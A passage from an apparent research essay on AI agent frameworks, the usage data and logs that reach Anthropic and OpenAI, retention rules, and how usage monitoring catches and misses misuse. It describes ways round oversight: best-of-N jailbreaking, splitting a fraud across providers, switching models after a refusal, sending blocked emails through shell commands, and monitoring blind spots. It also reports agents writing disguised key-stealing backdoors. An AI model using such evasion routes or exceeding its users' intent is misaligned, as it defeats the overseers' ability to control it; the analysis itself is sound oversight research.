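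A month after the SDK's release, LangChain's founder argued against it in *How to think about agent frameworks* (Chase, 2025), a response to OpenAI's guide to agents. He admitted that the guide had angered him and called some of its claims misguided. His main argument extends his complaint about the Assistants API, that programmers need to control what the model reads. He wrote that agents sometimes fail because the model isn't good enough, but more often because it received wrong or incomplete information.

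He thought the Agents SDK took that control away, though he liked its handoffs. The SDK offers a ready-made agent object that takes a model, instructions and tools, and hides the logic in between. Anyone who wants to change that logic has to edit the library's source code. By his account, LangChain had made the same mistake two years earlier with its own agent class, and its users had also lacked control.

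Chase also distinguished agents, in which the model decides what to do next, from workflows, in which ordinary code sets the order of steps. He found that nearly all production systems mixed the two. The wholesaler could build a workflow in which its own code finds the late buyers and looks up their addresses, and the model only writes the letters. That would be cheaper and easier to predict than an agent that makes every decision, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's guides both recommend checking for a simpler solution first. The workflow would also send the model developer far less information, only requests to write letters.

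His essay also promotes LangGraph, LangChain's competing framework. But he concedes, against his own interest, that a simple loop with tools can be enough if somebody has trained the model on the task, as OpenAI did for Deep Research, its agent for writing researched reports. At the time he thought only the large model developers could do this training. If he is right, they have an advantage in common tasks such as research and coding, but much less of one in tasks specific to one company, such as its way of handling late payments.

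Few figures could settle whether competitors have pushed LangChain aside. Sequoia Capital's *LangChain* put the company's downloads at 90 million a month and its reach at 35% of the Fortune 500. Sequoia, a venture capital firm, has an interest in LangChain's success, and the downloads include automated ones. Even so, figures this high indicate that competitors have not pushed it aside. OpenAI and LangChain also have customers in common. OpenAI's AgentKit announcement presented Klarna's support agent and Clay's sales agent as successes on its platform, while Sequoia named Klarna among the users of LangGraph and Clay among those of LangSmith, LangChain's product for monitoring agents. A company can easily use an open framework for the agent loop, OpenAI for the model and a third product for the records.

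*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) provides the most careful evidence on how companies build agents. It drew on 20 interviews with teams that had deployed agents and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom worked on deployed systems. It found that teams made their agents reliable through the design of the whole system rather than advances in algorithms, which fits Chase's emphasis on control. The study can't show whether in-house kits displaced open ones, because a single survey can't measure change over time and 86 people are too few to estimate market shares. The researchers believed it was the first technical account of how agents in production are built. The earlier surveys they cite covered other aspects of adoption, such as whether business executives thought agents paid off.

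The model developers did set the format. Willison noted in March 2025 that other companies had widely cloned OpenAI's chat API as an informal standard, and he worried about an industry that copied one company's proprietary design. That copying also allows the Agents SDK to run on competitors' models and makes it easier for customers to leave OpenAI.

In *On Agent Frameworks and Agent Observability*, Chase (February 2026) wrote that LangChain had built three generations of frameworks and that frameworks would stay useful only if they changed as fast as the models. He added that LangSmith works with agents that don't use LangChain's libraries. When customers send their traces there, LangChain has the fullest record of what an agent did, while the model developer has only the API requests.

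## From Claude Code to the Claude Agent SDK, and the limits on outside harnesses

Anthropic built its agent kit from Claude Code, an agent already in daily use, whereas OpenAI wrote its Agents SDK for programmers who wanted to build agents. Claude Code is a coding tool from early 2025 that runs in a terminal, the window where programmers type commands. It reads a project's files, edits them, runs the program and tries again if something fails. Anthropic also offered Claude Code's harness as a library, the Claude Code SDK, and renamed it the Claude Agent SDK on 29 September 2025.

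Anthropic's *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK*, by the engineer Thariq Shihipar, explains the new name. Staff had been using Claude Code for research, video creation and note-taking, and its harness had begun to power almost all of the company's major agent loops. The main design principle, according to the post, is to give the model a computer. By searching files and running shell commands, the model can do work that no programmer has written a function for. The SDK also stopped loading Claude Code's system prompt by default, according to Anthropic's migration guide, so an agent built for other work, such as chasing invoices, no longer starts with instructions meant for a coding tool.

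### The invoice agent gets a computer

Suppose the wholesaler keeps its invoices as text files in a folder. The Agent SDK runs the agent loop and comes with tools for files, shell commands and the web, so the programmer writes a prompt but no function for finding late payers. In the first turn, the model might call `Grep` to search the files for the word "unpaid". It then calls `Bash`, the shell tool, with a short script that compares the due dates with today's date. Next it opens the two late buyers' files with `Read` to find their addresses, and sends both reminders through the mail company's MCP server.

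The programmer still has to decide what the agent may do. The settings could look like this:

```python
options = ClaudeAgentOptions(
    allowed_tools=["Read", "Glob", "Grep"],
    disallowed_tools=["WebSearch", "WebFetch"],
    permission_mode="default",
    max_turns=30,
)
```

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* explains these options. The agent can read and search files without asking, and it can't use the two web tools at all. Any other call, including a shell command or an email, goes to a function that the wholesaler writes, which might show the call to a clerk. Without that function, the SDK refuses the call. The run stops after thirty turns with tool calls, though the default is no limit. Customers can also choose looser modes. One approves file edits automatically, another has a classifier model judge each request, and `bypassPermissions` approves nearly everything. Anthropic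 recommends `bypassPermissions` only for isolated machines.

The wholesaler can also add a hook, a piece of its own code that runs at a set point in the loop, such as before each tool call. A hook could reject any email to an address that isn't on the list of buyers, even if the clerk had stopped reading the requests. The model then receives a rejection message, and according to Anthropic it typically tries a different approach. It might send the same email with a shell command, so the hook has to check `Bash` calls as well.

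When the conversation nears the limit of the context window, the SDK compacts it by replacing older messages with a summary, which may omit some details. If the original prompt mentioned that Harbour Cafe had an agreed extension, that fact may be missing from the context by the fortieth invoice. Anthropic advises customers to put lasting rules in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the SDK adds to every request.

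Subagents also save space, because only their final answers go back to the main agent. Each subagent has its own instructions and starts without the main agent's history. The wholesaler's agent could have a subagent read each buyer's correspondence for signs of a dispute, and get back a few sentences about each buyer instead of hundreds of emails.

Most of the SDK's features existed in the open scaffolds of 2023. Its loop is the ReAct cycle, and the ReAct experiments also capped the number of steps. AutoGPT's commands included editing files, running Python and starting another agent. AutoGPT relied on the model to save important information to files, whereas the SDK writes its summary automatically. Those scaffolds already had code that carried out the model's requests, which is where permission checks belong. Anthropic moved away from the vector database that AutoGPT and BabyAGI had used.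 It suggests starting with ordinary file search because searching by meaning, though usually faster, is less accurate, harder to maintain and less transparent.

Anthropic's advantage was that it could adjust the harness and the model together. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early as its context window filled up, so engineers added context resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had the problem, and the resets became "dead weight". Outside programmers could discover such quirks by testing, but they would have to repeat the tests for every new model. Tuning a harness to Claude also makes it harder to switch to a competitor's model, which the harness may not suit.

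### What runs locally and what Anthropic receives

According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, the SDK starts the Claude Code program as a separate process on the customer's machine. The wholesaler stores its invoices and runs shell commands and permission checks on its own computers, while the model runs elsewhere. If the wholesaler uses Anthropic's own API, Anthropic receives whatever the model reads, such as the lines that `Grep` finds and the files that `Read` opens. But if a script goes through a thousand invoices and prints two names, Anthropic receives only the script and the two names.

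A shell tool also makes the traffic harder to classify. As with OpenAI's `sql_query` example, a call to `Bash` shows little without the command inside it, which could list a folder or send forty emails.

Claude Code also sends telemetry, which is data about its own operation. Anthropic's *Data usage* lists what Claude Code sends by default. The defaults differ for customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry.

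| Data | Contents | Anthropic's API | Bedrock, Vertex AI, Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage metrics | Speed, reliability and usage patterns, without code or file paths | On | Off |
| Error logs, which go to an outside service called Sentry | Operational errors | On | Off |
| Feedback reports | The whole conversation, including code, when a user runs `/feedback` | Available | Off |
| Survey answers | The user's rating of a session | On | On |
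| Web safety check | The name of the site the agent is about to fetch | On | On |

Customers can turn off each of these. According to Anthropic's *Data policies*, the metrics originally went to Statsig, another outside service, but according to the current documentation they go to Anthropic. Anthropic describes these defaults for Claude Code, and they presumably apply to the SDK too, because it runs the same program.

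The web safety check sends Anthropic the site's name, which Anthropic compares with a list of blocked sites. If the wholesaler allowed `WebFetch` and the agent looked up Mill Lane Deli's website, Anthropic would receive the site's name but not the page, even if the wholesaler used Claude through Amazon. A shell command that downloaded the same page would skip the check because it would not go through `WebFetch`.

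Customers can turn on traces, which are off by default, to record each model request, tool call and wait for permission, with each subagent's work nested under the call that started it. The program sends the traces to a collector the customer chooses, and leaves out what the agent read and wrote unless the customer opts in. OpenAI's Agents SDK sends its traces to OpenAI by default, so OpenAI can get a much fuller record than the metrics Anthropic receives.

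Anthropic's traces don't identify the end user either. They record only the credential that the program used to call Claude. A software firm that serves many wholesalers can add their names, but only to its own records, which Anthropic does not receive.

### Managed Agents

A customer that uses the SDK still has to host it. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) lists what this involves, such as keeping a process alive for hours, storing its history, isolating the code the model writes and keeping passwords away from that code. On 8 April 2026 Anthropic opened a public beta of Claude Managed Agents, which runs the harness on Anthropic's own servers. The launch post, Anthropic's *Agenti Claude gestiti* (2026), puts the price at $0.08 per hour of active running time, on top of the usual token charges. A ten-minute invoice run would add just over a cent.

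The customer defines an agent (its model, instructions and tools) and an environment, the sandbox where the agent's commands run. Each run is a session. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, customers can also schedule runs, so the wholesaler's own program wouldn't have to start the Monday job.

In the first design, Anthropic's engineers put the harness, the sandbox and the session history in one container, a sealed-off environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. A bug in the harness, a dropped network packet and a dead container all looked the same from outside. Engineers could have looked inside the container, but it often held customers' data, so in practice Anthropic could not debug these failures.

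Anthropic therefore separated the three. The harness now runs outside the sandbox, and a separate session log records each model call, tool call and result. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and carries on from the last event. For the invoice agent, the log would normally show which buyers have already had a reminder. But if the harness crashed after an email went out and before the log recorded it, the buyer could still get a second reminder.

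With Managed Agents, Anthropic holds several things that stay with the wholesaler when it uses the library:

| | Agent SDK on the wholesaler's machine | Managed Agents in Anthropic's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the run | Anthropic receives separate API requests, and the wholesaler's disk holds the transcript | Anthropic holds one log of the whole session |
| Messages that compaction removes | The transcript keeps them | The session log keeps them |
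| Shell commands | The wholesaler runs them and reports the output | Anthropic runs them in its sandbox |
| Files the agent creates | On the wholesaler's disk | In Anthropic's sandbox |
| Access token for the mail account | With the wholesaler | In an encrypted vault at Anthropic |

The session log links the requests from one job, as a run does in OpenAI's Assistants API. It also keeps the early steps after the model has only a summary of them.

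Keeping the token in a vault protects it from the agent. In the single container, a hostile note could expose the credentials just by getting the model to read its own environment. Now a proxy fetches the token and calls the mail server, so code in the sandbox never has access to it. But Anthropic now stores the token for the wholesaler's mail account, whereas OpenAI's MCP tool received the token with each request and did not keep it.

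In May 2026 Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced self-hosted sandboxes, which run the agent's commands on the customer's infrastructure while Anthropic still runs the loop. Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about who stores the transcripts in that case. The overview applies the same storage rule to self-hosted sandboxes as to the rest of the service, but *API and data retention* makes an exception for "self-hosted Claude Managed Agents", whose transcripts the customer stores.

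OpenAI followed five months later with its Agents API, which works similarly. Neither company requires hosting, and Anthropic still recommends its ordinary API to customers who want to write their own loop and control the details.

### The January 2026 block

Programmers could also use an outside harness with Claude by buying an API key and paying per token. Some paid less by using one of Anthropic's consumer subscriptions, which cost up to $200 a month and include Claude Code at a flat rate. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, logged in with a user's subscription and sent Anthropic's servers headers that identified it as Claude Code.

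In January 2026 Anthropic blocked this. Shihipar announced on X that the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness", VentureBeat reported. The new checks also banned some accounts by mistake, and Anthropic began restoring them. Shihipar argued that unauthorised harnesses caused bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic couldn't properly diagnose. He wrote that their traffic lacked the usual telemetry, which made it hard to help users who ran into problems.

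Many programmers thought the real reason was money. On the forum Hacker News, they compared the subscription to an all-you-can-eat buffet where Anthropic controlled how fast people could eat. An agent in an outside harness could write, test and fix code all night at the flat rate. One user, dfabulich, estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 of tokens at API prices. David Heinemeier Hansson, creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the block "very customer hostile". Others were more sympathetic. A developer who posts as banteg thought Anthropic had been gentle, since it could have closed the accounts or charged them API prices retroactively.

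Critics also worried about lock-in, since a programmer who relies on a flat-rate subscription can keep that price only by staying with Anthropic's tool. That same week, staff at xAI, a competing AI company, could no longer use Claude through the code editor Cursor. VentureBeat's sources said this was a separate action, based on a clause in Anthropic's terms that forbids customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access in August 2025 for similar reasons.

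After the block, OpenCode could still use Claude through the API, which stayed open to any harness. Its team soon launched a $200 monthly plan that reportedly sent requests through a business API gateway. OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, also said he was working with OpenAI to let Codex subscribers use their plans in OpenCode.

In April 2026 Anthropic stopped its subscriptions from covering outside agent tools, the best known being OpenClaw, and directed users of those tools to the API or paid extra usage, as Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* reported. In May it allowed the tools on paid plans again, but with a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*.

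### Was visibility a motive?

Shihipar's explanation is plausible in part, since Anthropic can more easily investigate a complaint that a limit ran out too soon when its own program sends telemetry. But telemetry can't have been the main reason for the block, because Anthropic doesn't require it elsewhere. Claude Code users can switch it off with one setting, and API customers can run OpenCode without sending any of Claude Code's metrics. According to Anthropic's documentation, outside developers also need approval to offer their users a Claude subscription login, even in products built with the Agent SDK, which runs Anthropic's own program. These rules make more sense as rules about payment.

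The price difference doesn't fully explain the block either. The $1,000 estimate was for Claude Code itself, so Anthropic was already giving heavy users of its own tool a large discount on tokens that it wouldn't extend to users of other tools. Boris Cherny, who announced the April change, said the company's subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that it was giving priority to customers of its own products and API, which comes close to the critics' reading. Capacity was a real constraint too, and Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* ties the advertised limits to ordinary, individual use of Claude Code and the Agent SDK, which hardly describes an agent that runs around the clock.

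Anthropic mostly gave other reasons for building the kits. Shihipar's 2025 post was about making agents more capable. In the Managed Agents announcements, Anthropic promised customers faster development, safer credentials and sessions that survive a crash. Customers could also inspect "every tool call, decision, and failure mode", which Anthropic marketed as a way to debug their own agents. When Anthropic's engineers redesigned the service, they wanted better information for themselves so they could find out why sessions failed. Neither they nor Shihipar mentioned catching misuse, though such records can help with that too. Anthropic has since used Claude Code sessions to study how people supervise agents.

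When Anthropic wanted information for safety reasons, it said so and didn't depend on the harness to get it. Claude Code on the web runs on Anthropic's machines and sends all its outgoing traffic through a proxy for "audit logging and abuse prevention". For its most capable recent models, which it calls Covered Models, Anthropic requires limited data retention and review "as a part of our safety work", according to its privacy pages. This applies whether customers use Claude Code, OpenCode or a loop they wrote themselves. OpenAI had been similarly open in 2023 about studying how people used ChatGPT plugins.

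On this evidence, the information that in-house harnesses gave Anthropic about possible misuse was mostly a by-product, and supporting and debugging its products was a secondary motive. But the evidence is largely product announcements, and companies have little reason to advertise monitoring to potential customers. A stronger sign is that Anthropic let customers turn off the metrics and sent the detailed traces to the customers' own collectors. It would probably have done neither if it had built the library mainly to watch agents.

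## Which records reach the model developer, and how long they are kept

Suppose a fraudster builds a copy of the wholesaler's invoice agent and uses it to send fake invoices, payable within thirty days. A victim pays on the last day, discovers a week later that the supplier doesn't exist, and complains. By then the model developer has probably deleted the prompts that produced the invoice.

OpenAI keeps its abuse monitoring logs, which can contain prompts, replies and classifier results, for up to thirty days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets the same limit for API traffic, with similar exceptions. Anthropic's developer documentation says the company doesn't keep conversation content by default except for its strongest models,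 although its console labels thirty-day retention as the standard setting.

Anthropic may keep a session's inputs and outputs longer, for up to two years, if its automated systems flag the session. So the victim's complaint can lead back to the prompts only if a classifier flagged the session when the model wrote the letter. Flagging it is difficult, because a fake invoice can read exactly like a real one.

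### What zero data retention covers

Customers who don't want the model developer to keep their traffic for even thirty days can apply for stricter limits on retention. OpenAI offers two options and must approve customers for either. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps the customer's content out of the abuse logs but still lets the customer use features that store data. Zero Data Retention also keeps content out of the logs, and it makes the API treat `store` as false even when a request sets it to true. In return, customers take responsibility for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies. Under either option, OpenAI still keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review. The classifier also scans the screenshots an agent sends when it operates a computer.

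Anthropic's zero data retention has a wider exception. The company still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and it may keep the text of flagged sessions for up to two years, as it does for other customers.

The arrangement also doesn't cover everything an agent might use. If the wholesaler had zero data retention and no classifier flagged its sessions, the rules for each part of the invoice agent would be as follows.

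| Part of the invoice agent | At OpenAI | At Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that the wholesaler runs itself | Keeps no prompts or replies | Keeps no prompts or replies |
| A mail server that the API calls through MCP | Keeps nothing itself, but the mail company's rules apply | Keeps data under its standard policy |
| Code in the model developer's sandbox | Files stay until the sandbox expires | Data stays for up to 30 days |
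| Uploaded documents, such as credit terms | Keeps them until the customer deletes them | Keeps them until they expire or the customer deletes them |
| Hosted agent loop (Agents API or Managed Agents) | Keeps the data until the customer deletes it | Keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them |

Anthropic's API doesn't block the excluded features. A programmer at the wholesaler could add the MCP connector to a request, and Anthropic would keep data from it without returning an error. Anthropic treats this as the customer's choice to step outside the arrangement. It is stricter with Claude Code on its Enterprise plan, where it disables features that need to store prompts or replies.

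Zero data retention excludes most of the hosted features that give model developers a linked record of an agent's work, such as session logs and stored files. A law firm or bank that needs zero data retention therefore has good reason to write its own agent loop and run its own tools, as programmers did in 2023. The model developer then keeps almost no record of some of the most sensitive work it processes for customers.

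### Thirty days for the strongest models

Anthropic ended the option of no data retention for its strongest models on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires data from both to be kept for at least thirty days on every platform that offers them. Anthropic has since added versions 5.1 and 5.2 of each. If an organisation without data retention tries to use Fable 5, the API returns an error. The organisation can turn on retention for one workspace, a division of its account, without changing the others.

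Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains why screening each request as it arrives isn't enough. One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. If each variant independently had a 1% chance of passing a filter, an attacker who sent 500 would get at least one through more than 99% of the time. A single variant might look like a clumsy question, so a system needs to have kept the earlier ones to recognize the series as an attack.

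By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. When an automated system flags content, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. After thirty days, Anthropic deletes the conversations that were not flagged.

Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic had foreseen the complaints, having admitted in a report that customers used to zero retention would dislike the change and that it could hurt the business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

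OpenAI didn't follow Anthropic. On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised to keep zero data retention for its most advanced models, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' approaches. However, on its data page, OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers, after written notice. OpenAI then either stores their content in encrypted logs that people can't review unless the law requires it, or applies Safety Retention, which lets staff read content that the classifiers flag. Safety Retention is for cases where OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity".

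### Logs in the customer's own cloud

Customers' objections were mostly practical. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* draws on talks with more than a hundred of them, including large US banks. A company that lets a new vendor hold its data may have to notify all of its own customers and update their contracts. Some companies also work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports. They want their own staff to do any human review of suspicious conversations.

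In response, Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which still requires prompts and replies to be kept for thirty days but lets the customer store them in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Metz reported that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which scans the stored data periodically, for fifteen minutes at a time. If the scan finds something, the customer receives an alert with details of the conversations involved. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't open the conversations. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the alerts contain no prompts or replies. The system also looks for agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database.

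OpenAI's Private Safety Processing works in much the same way. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests, the customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the activity. OpenAI can act against an account based on this information, and a customer who disagrees can send it evidence. Metz reported that OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts and replies from the company even while its models process them.

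Customer-held logs suit a bank that wants to find a stolen key or an agent that has gone wrong, but they are poorly suited to catching the fraudster with the fake invoices. The fraudster would receive the full alert, while the model developer would have to decide from a category and a severity rating whether to close the account. A dishonest customer would also have a motive to alter or delete logs that it controls, and neither company's announcement explains how the scan would detect this. The risk is smaller because both companies choose who gets these terms, and a new account with a stolen credit card is unlikely to qualify.

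Anthropic opened the public beta in late November 2026. Until then, it let eligible customers use the Fable models with no data retention for their own internal business applications. For several months, some of the largest companies could therefore use Fable with less of a record than an individual with an ordinary API key. Anthropic kept running its real-time classifiers on this traffic, but in June it had called screening requests as they arrive insufficient.

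### Who is behind a request

Anthropic and OpenAI can look for patterns across requests only if they know which requests to compare. The most reliable link is the account that owns the API key, but it identifies the paying customer rather than the person making the request, as with the wholesaler whose clerks share a key. If a thief copies that key, the thief's requests also appear to come from the wholesaler. Anthropic gives this as one reason for keeping data, since stolen credentials are hard to detect without a history of normal use for comparison.

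Customers can also choose to give Anthropic information about their own end customers by creating user profiles in its API. The profiles contain no prompts or outputs. The software firm that sells invoice agents to five hundred wholesalers could create a profile for each of them. If one wholesaler then started sending fraudulent letters, Anthropic might be able to tell it apart from the others instead of treating the firm's whole account as the problem. Anthropic keeps the profiles until the customer deletes them, even if the customer has zero data retention. The firm may not want to share its customer list, and a fraudulent firm could submit a fake one.

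Model developers make some identity checks when they grant access. OpenAI must approve an organisation before it gets zero data retention. Anthropic turns on zero data retention separately for each organisation, and limits the Mythos models to approved partners. Through these checks, the model developer learns who signed the contract, which is most useful when the same company also does the work.

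The retention rules also depend on the account. If a programmer at a company with zero data retention signs in to Claude Code with a personal account, the company's arrangement doesn't cover that session. Anthropic offers administrators a setting that forces staff to log in through the right organisation.

### Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Many companies buy Claude from the cloud provider that already hosts their other systems. The product a customer picks determines which company is the data processor, the term in privacy law for a company that handles data on a customer's behalf.

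| Where the wholesaler buys Claude | Data processor | Where 30 days of Fable prompts stay by default |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | With Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon's cloud | Anthropic | With Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | In Amazon's cloud |
| Google Cloud, the version that Anthropic manages | Anthropic | With Anthropic |
| Google Cloud, the version that Google manages | Google | In Google's cloud |
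| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Set for each Azure subscription |

The two Amazon products offer the same model, but with Bedrock the retained data stays with Amazon. Anthropic refers Bedrock customers to Amazon's documentation for the retention rules. On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic is the data processor, so a big cloud provider does not always stand between the customer and Anthropic.

The new safeguards follow the same division. On Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the monitoring, and Pogorelec reported that the entire data flow stays inside that provider's environment. Metz reported that Anthropic receives an alert of its own, but did not say whether this includes alerts from Bedrock. If it doesn't, Anthropic could miss a campaign run on its own model, and a fraudster with accounts at both Anthropic and Amazon would leave part of the evidence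 with each company.

Reselling can make another company the deployer, as Chan and colleagues use the word. They define the deployer and the developer separately for this reason, and give Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models in its own products as an example. When a customer buys through a cloud provider, the information goes to that provider, which didn't train the model and sees only the traffic on its own platform.

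### Six years of Claude Code transcripts

In August 2026 Anthropic added a way for an organisation's administrators to retrieve full transcripts of their staff's local Claude Code sessions, which run on the customer's own machines, through its Compliance API. According to Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a transcript includes the user's prompts, shell commands, file edits and calls to MCP servers. Anthropic stores these transcripts for six years unless the organisation has set a different period, according to the company's documentation.

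This is seventy-odd times as long as the thirty days for API traffic, and is meant to serve the customer's own auditors. For an administrator to fetch the copies, they must be stored somewhere other than the programmer's laptop, so running Claude Code locally does not keep an organisation's records local.

The archive doesn't capture sessions under zero data retention, and Hyrax reported that it returns nothing for sessions through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. The archive doesn't redact passwords, so one typed in March 2026 could still be readable in 2032. Hyrax also pointed out that a transcript can show that an agent changed a database without showing whether anybody had authorised the change. Hyrax sells a code-review product meant to fill this gap, but the point holds for any log of what a model did.

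### Competitors' prompts and aggregate counts

Some customers compete with the company that runs the model, which gives them another reason to worry. Cognition sells autonomous coding agents built on Claude, and Anthropic sells a competing product, Claude Code. Anthropic could learn from Cognition's traffic how Cognition's product is instructed, which tools it uses and where it fails. When Cognition endorsed Anthropic's new safeguards, it said that "customer data and identities never leave our side".

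Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. That policy addresses one use of the data, and customer-held logs address several more, but neither hides how much a customer uses the API. OpenAI's data page lists usage statistics, billing information and account details as "system data", separate from customer content. A model developer that knows what a customer sells, and that the customer's spending has doubled every month, can guess which product to copy without reading a prompt.

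Chan and colleagues warn that the companies that provide access to agents would hold substantial power if much of society came to depend on agents. One company's agents may also give both financial and legal services, which different agencies usually regulate. Larger archives would add to that power. Yet Chan and colleagues also want more information about agents, because regulators can't oversee agents without it. They don't resolve this conflict, and they recommend more study of their proposed measures before anybody adopts them.

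Aggregated analysis partly solves this problem. Chan and colleagues describe how bias in an agent used to hire staff might become visible only across many companies that use such agents. A thirty-day log at one model developer would be poorly suited to finding this bias. Counts that the developer kept for years, without names or text, might work better and would reveal less. A model developer could also delete every email that agents wrote but keep a monthly count of how many agents had a function for sending email. Such counts can't identify who sent a fake invoice, however, and the developer decides what to count and whether to publish the results.

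### Several models, or none that the developer runs

All of these rules assume that one company's servers receive the whole job. To save money, a programmer might have the invoice agent read invoices with a cheap Google model and write the letters with Claude. A fraudster could split the work to avoid detection, asking OpenAI's model for a list of small firms and their likely suppliers, and Claude for a courteous payment reminder with the bank details left blank. The fraudster's own code would then fill in the details and send the letters. Each request would look like ordinary office work, even to a reviewer with that company's complete log.

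The new monitoring systems compare requests across sessions and accounts, but each covers only one company's traffic. To connect the parts of a fraud split between their models, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to share conversations that they have promised many customers not to read. A cloud provider that sold the fraudster access to both models might be able to connect them without the two companies sharing conversations. Subagents make this harder, because one agent can start another on a different company's model. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that there was no method for determining when an agent had created a subagent.

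An open-weight model runs on the customer's own machines, so no retention period or account check applies. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies that rent out computing power could help oversee large deployments of such models. That would miss small deployments, such as one used to produce a few thousand fake invoices, and anyone who owned the hardware.

Honest customers also have reasons to switch to open-weight models. If the wholesaler doesn't want its buyers' debts on anyone else's servers, running an open-weight model itself is simpler than applying for zero data retention, provided the model writes good enough letters. So the stricter a model developer's terms become, the more of its customers have reason to consider moving to models whose use it can't see.

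An agent can also change models halfway through a job. A fraudster might use Claude to plan a campaign, then switch to an open-weight model the first time Claude refuses a request. Anthropic would have a record of the plan and the refusal, which is useful evidence until it is deleted. But Anthropic couldn't tell from its own log whether the fraudster had switched models or given up.

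## What usage monitoring measured, caught and missed, 2025–2026

Thirty days of logs help only if somebody examines them, and people can't read the traffic of thousands of customers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) tested how much the company could learn by having Claude read it. The study covers individual tool calls from the public API, where customers build their own agents, and whole sessions from Claude Code.

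### A million tool calls

The researchers counted any AI system as an agent if it had tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages, so they didn't have to work out how each customer had built its loop. They took a random sample of 998,481 calls. Claude read each call with the system prompt and the preceding conversation, then judged whether the agent seemed to have safeguards, whether a person seemed to be involved and whether the action was reversible. It also scored each call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 meant it could do substantial harm.

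Anthropic's privacy rules kept the researchers from reading customers' calls themselves, so they used Clio, a tool for studying usage without exposing individual conversations. Claude labelled the calls, the software grouped similar ones into clusters, and the researchers worked with a short description of each cluster and its average scores. One cluster, in which agents automatically sent meeting reminders, averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. The wholesaler's payment reminders would probably score about the same.

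The system drops clusters with too few calls or too few customers. This protects a firm whose agent does something unusual enough to identify it, but it also hides a criminal who works alone. The fraudster who copied the invoice agent would either be grouped with many legitimate reminders or end up in a cluster too small to be reported. Anthropic acknowledges that the analysis doesn't show tasks that only a few customers perform.

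Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. It classified 73% as having some human involvement and 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Software engineering made up nearly half of all calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on the most complex.

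With a sample this large, chance hardly affects the results. The standard error for the 0.8% figure is √(0.008 × 0.992 / 998,481), or about 0.009 percentage points. Rating errors matter much more. The researchers checked Claude's ratings by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. A conversation can contain text that a person wrote even though nobody is steering the agent.

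Suppose p is the true share of calls with a person involved, and f is the share of unattended calls that Claude wrongly rates as attended. If Claude never misses a person who is there, it will report a share of q = p + f(1 − p), so p = (q − f) / (1 − f). If q is 73%, p is 70% when f is 10% and 61% when f is 30%. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But they are upper bounds only on the involvement Claude could infer from the text. If the wholesaler's clerk approves each email in the wholesaler's own program, Claude may rate the call as unattended.

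The 0.8% figure is even more sensitive to such mistakes. If Claude wrongly rated four in every thousand reversible calls as irreversible, about half of the calls counted in that figure would be errors. If it instead missed half of the irreversible calls, the true figure would be 1.6%.

The 0.8% figure is also a share of calls, and long jobs contribute more calls than short ones. The wholesaler's agent makes 25 calls to chase twelve late buyers, and twelve of those are emails it can't take back. A coding agent might make 500 calls and do only one irreversible thing, such as publishing the finished program. Both agents have done something irreversible, but only 13 of their 525 calls (2.5%) are irreversible. Anthropic warns that its sample over-represents work with many steps, such as repeated file edits. Even so, 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 calls.

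Anthropic also could not tell which actions were real. It could not determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered went through, and it believed that many apparent data thefts were tests. In one of the riskiest clusters, which had an average risk of 6.0 and autonomy of 8.0, agents wrote backdoors to steal API keys and disguised them as ordinary features. A security firm testing Claude and a thief using it could both produce the same tool call. OpenAI had the same problem in 2023 with the word "sent".

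### Calls without a session

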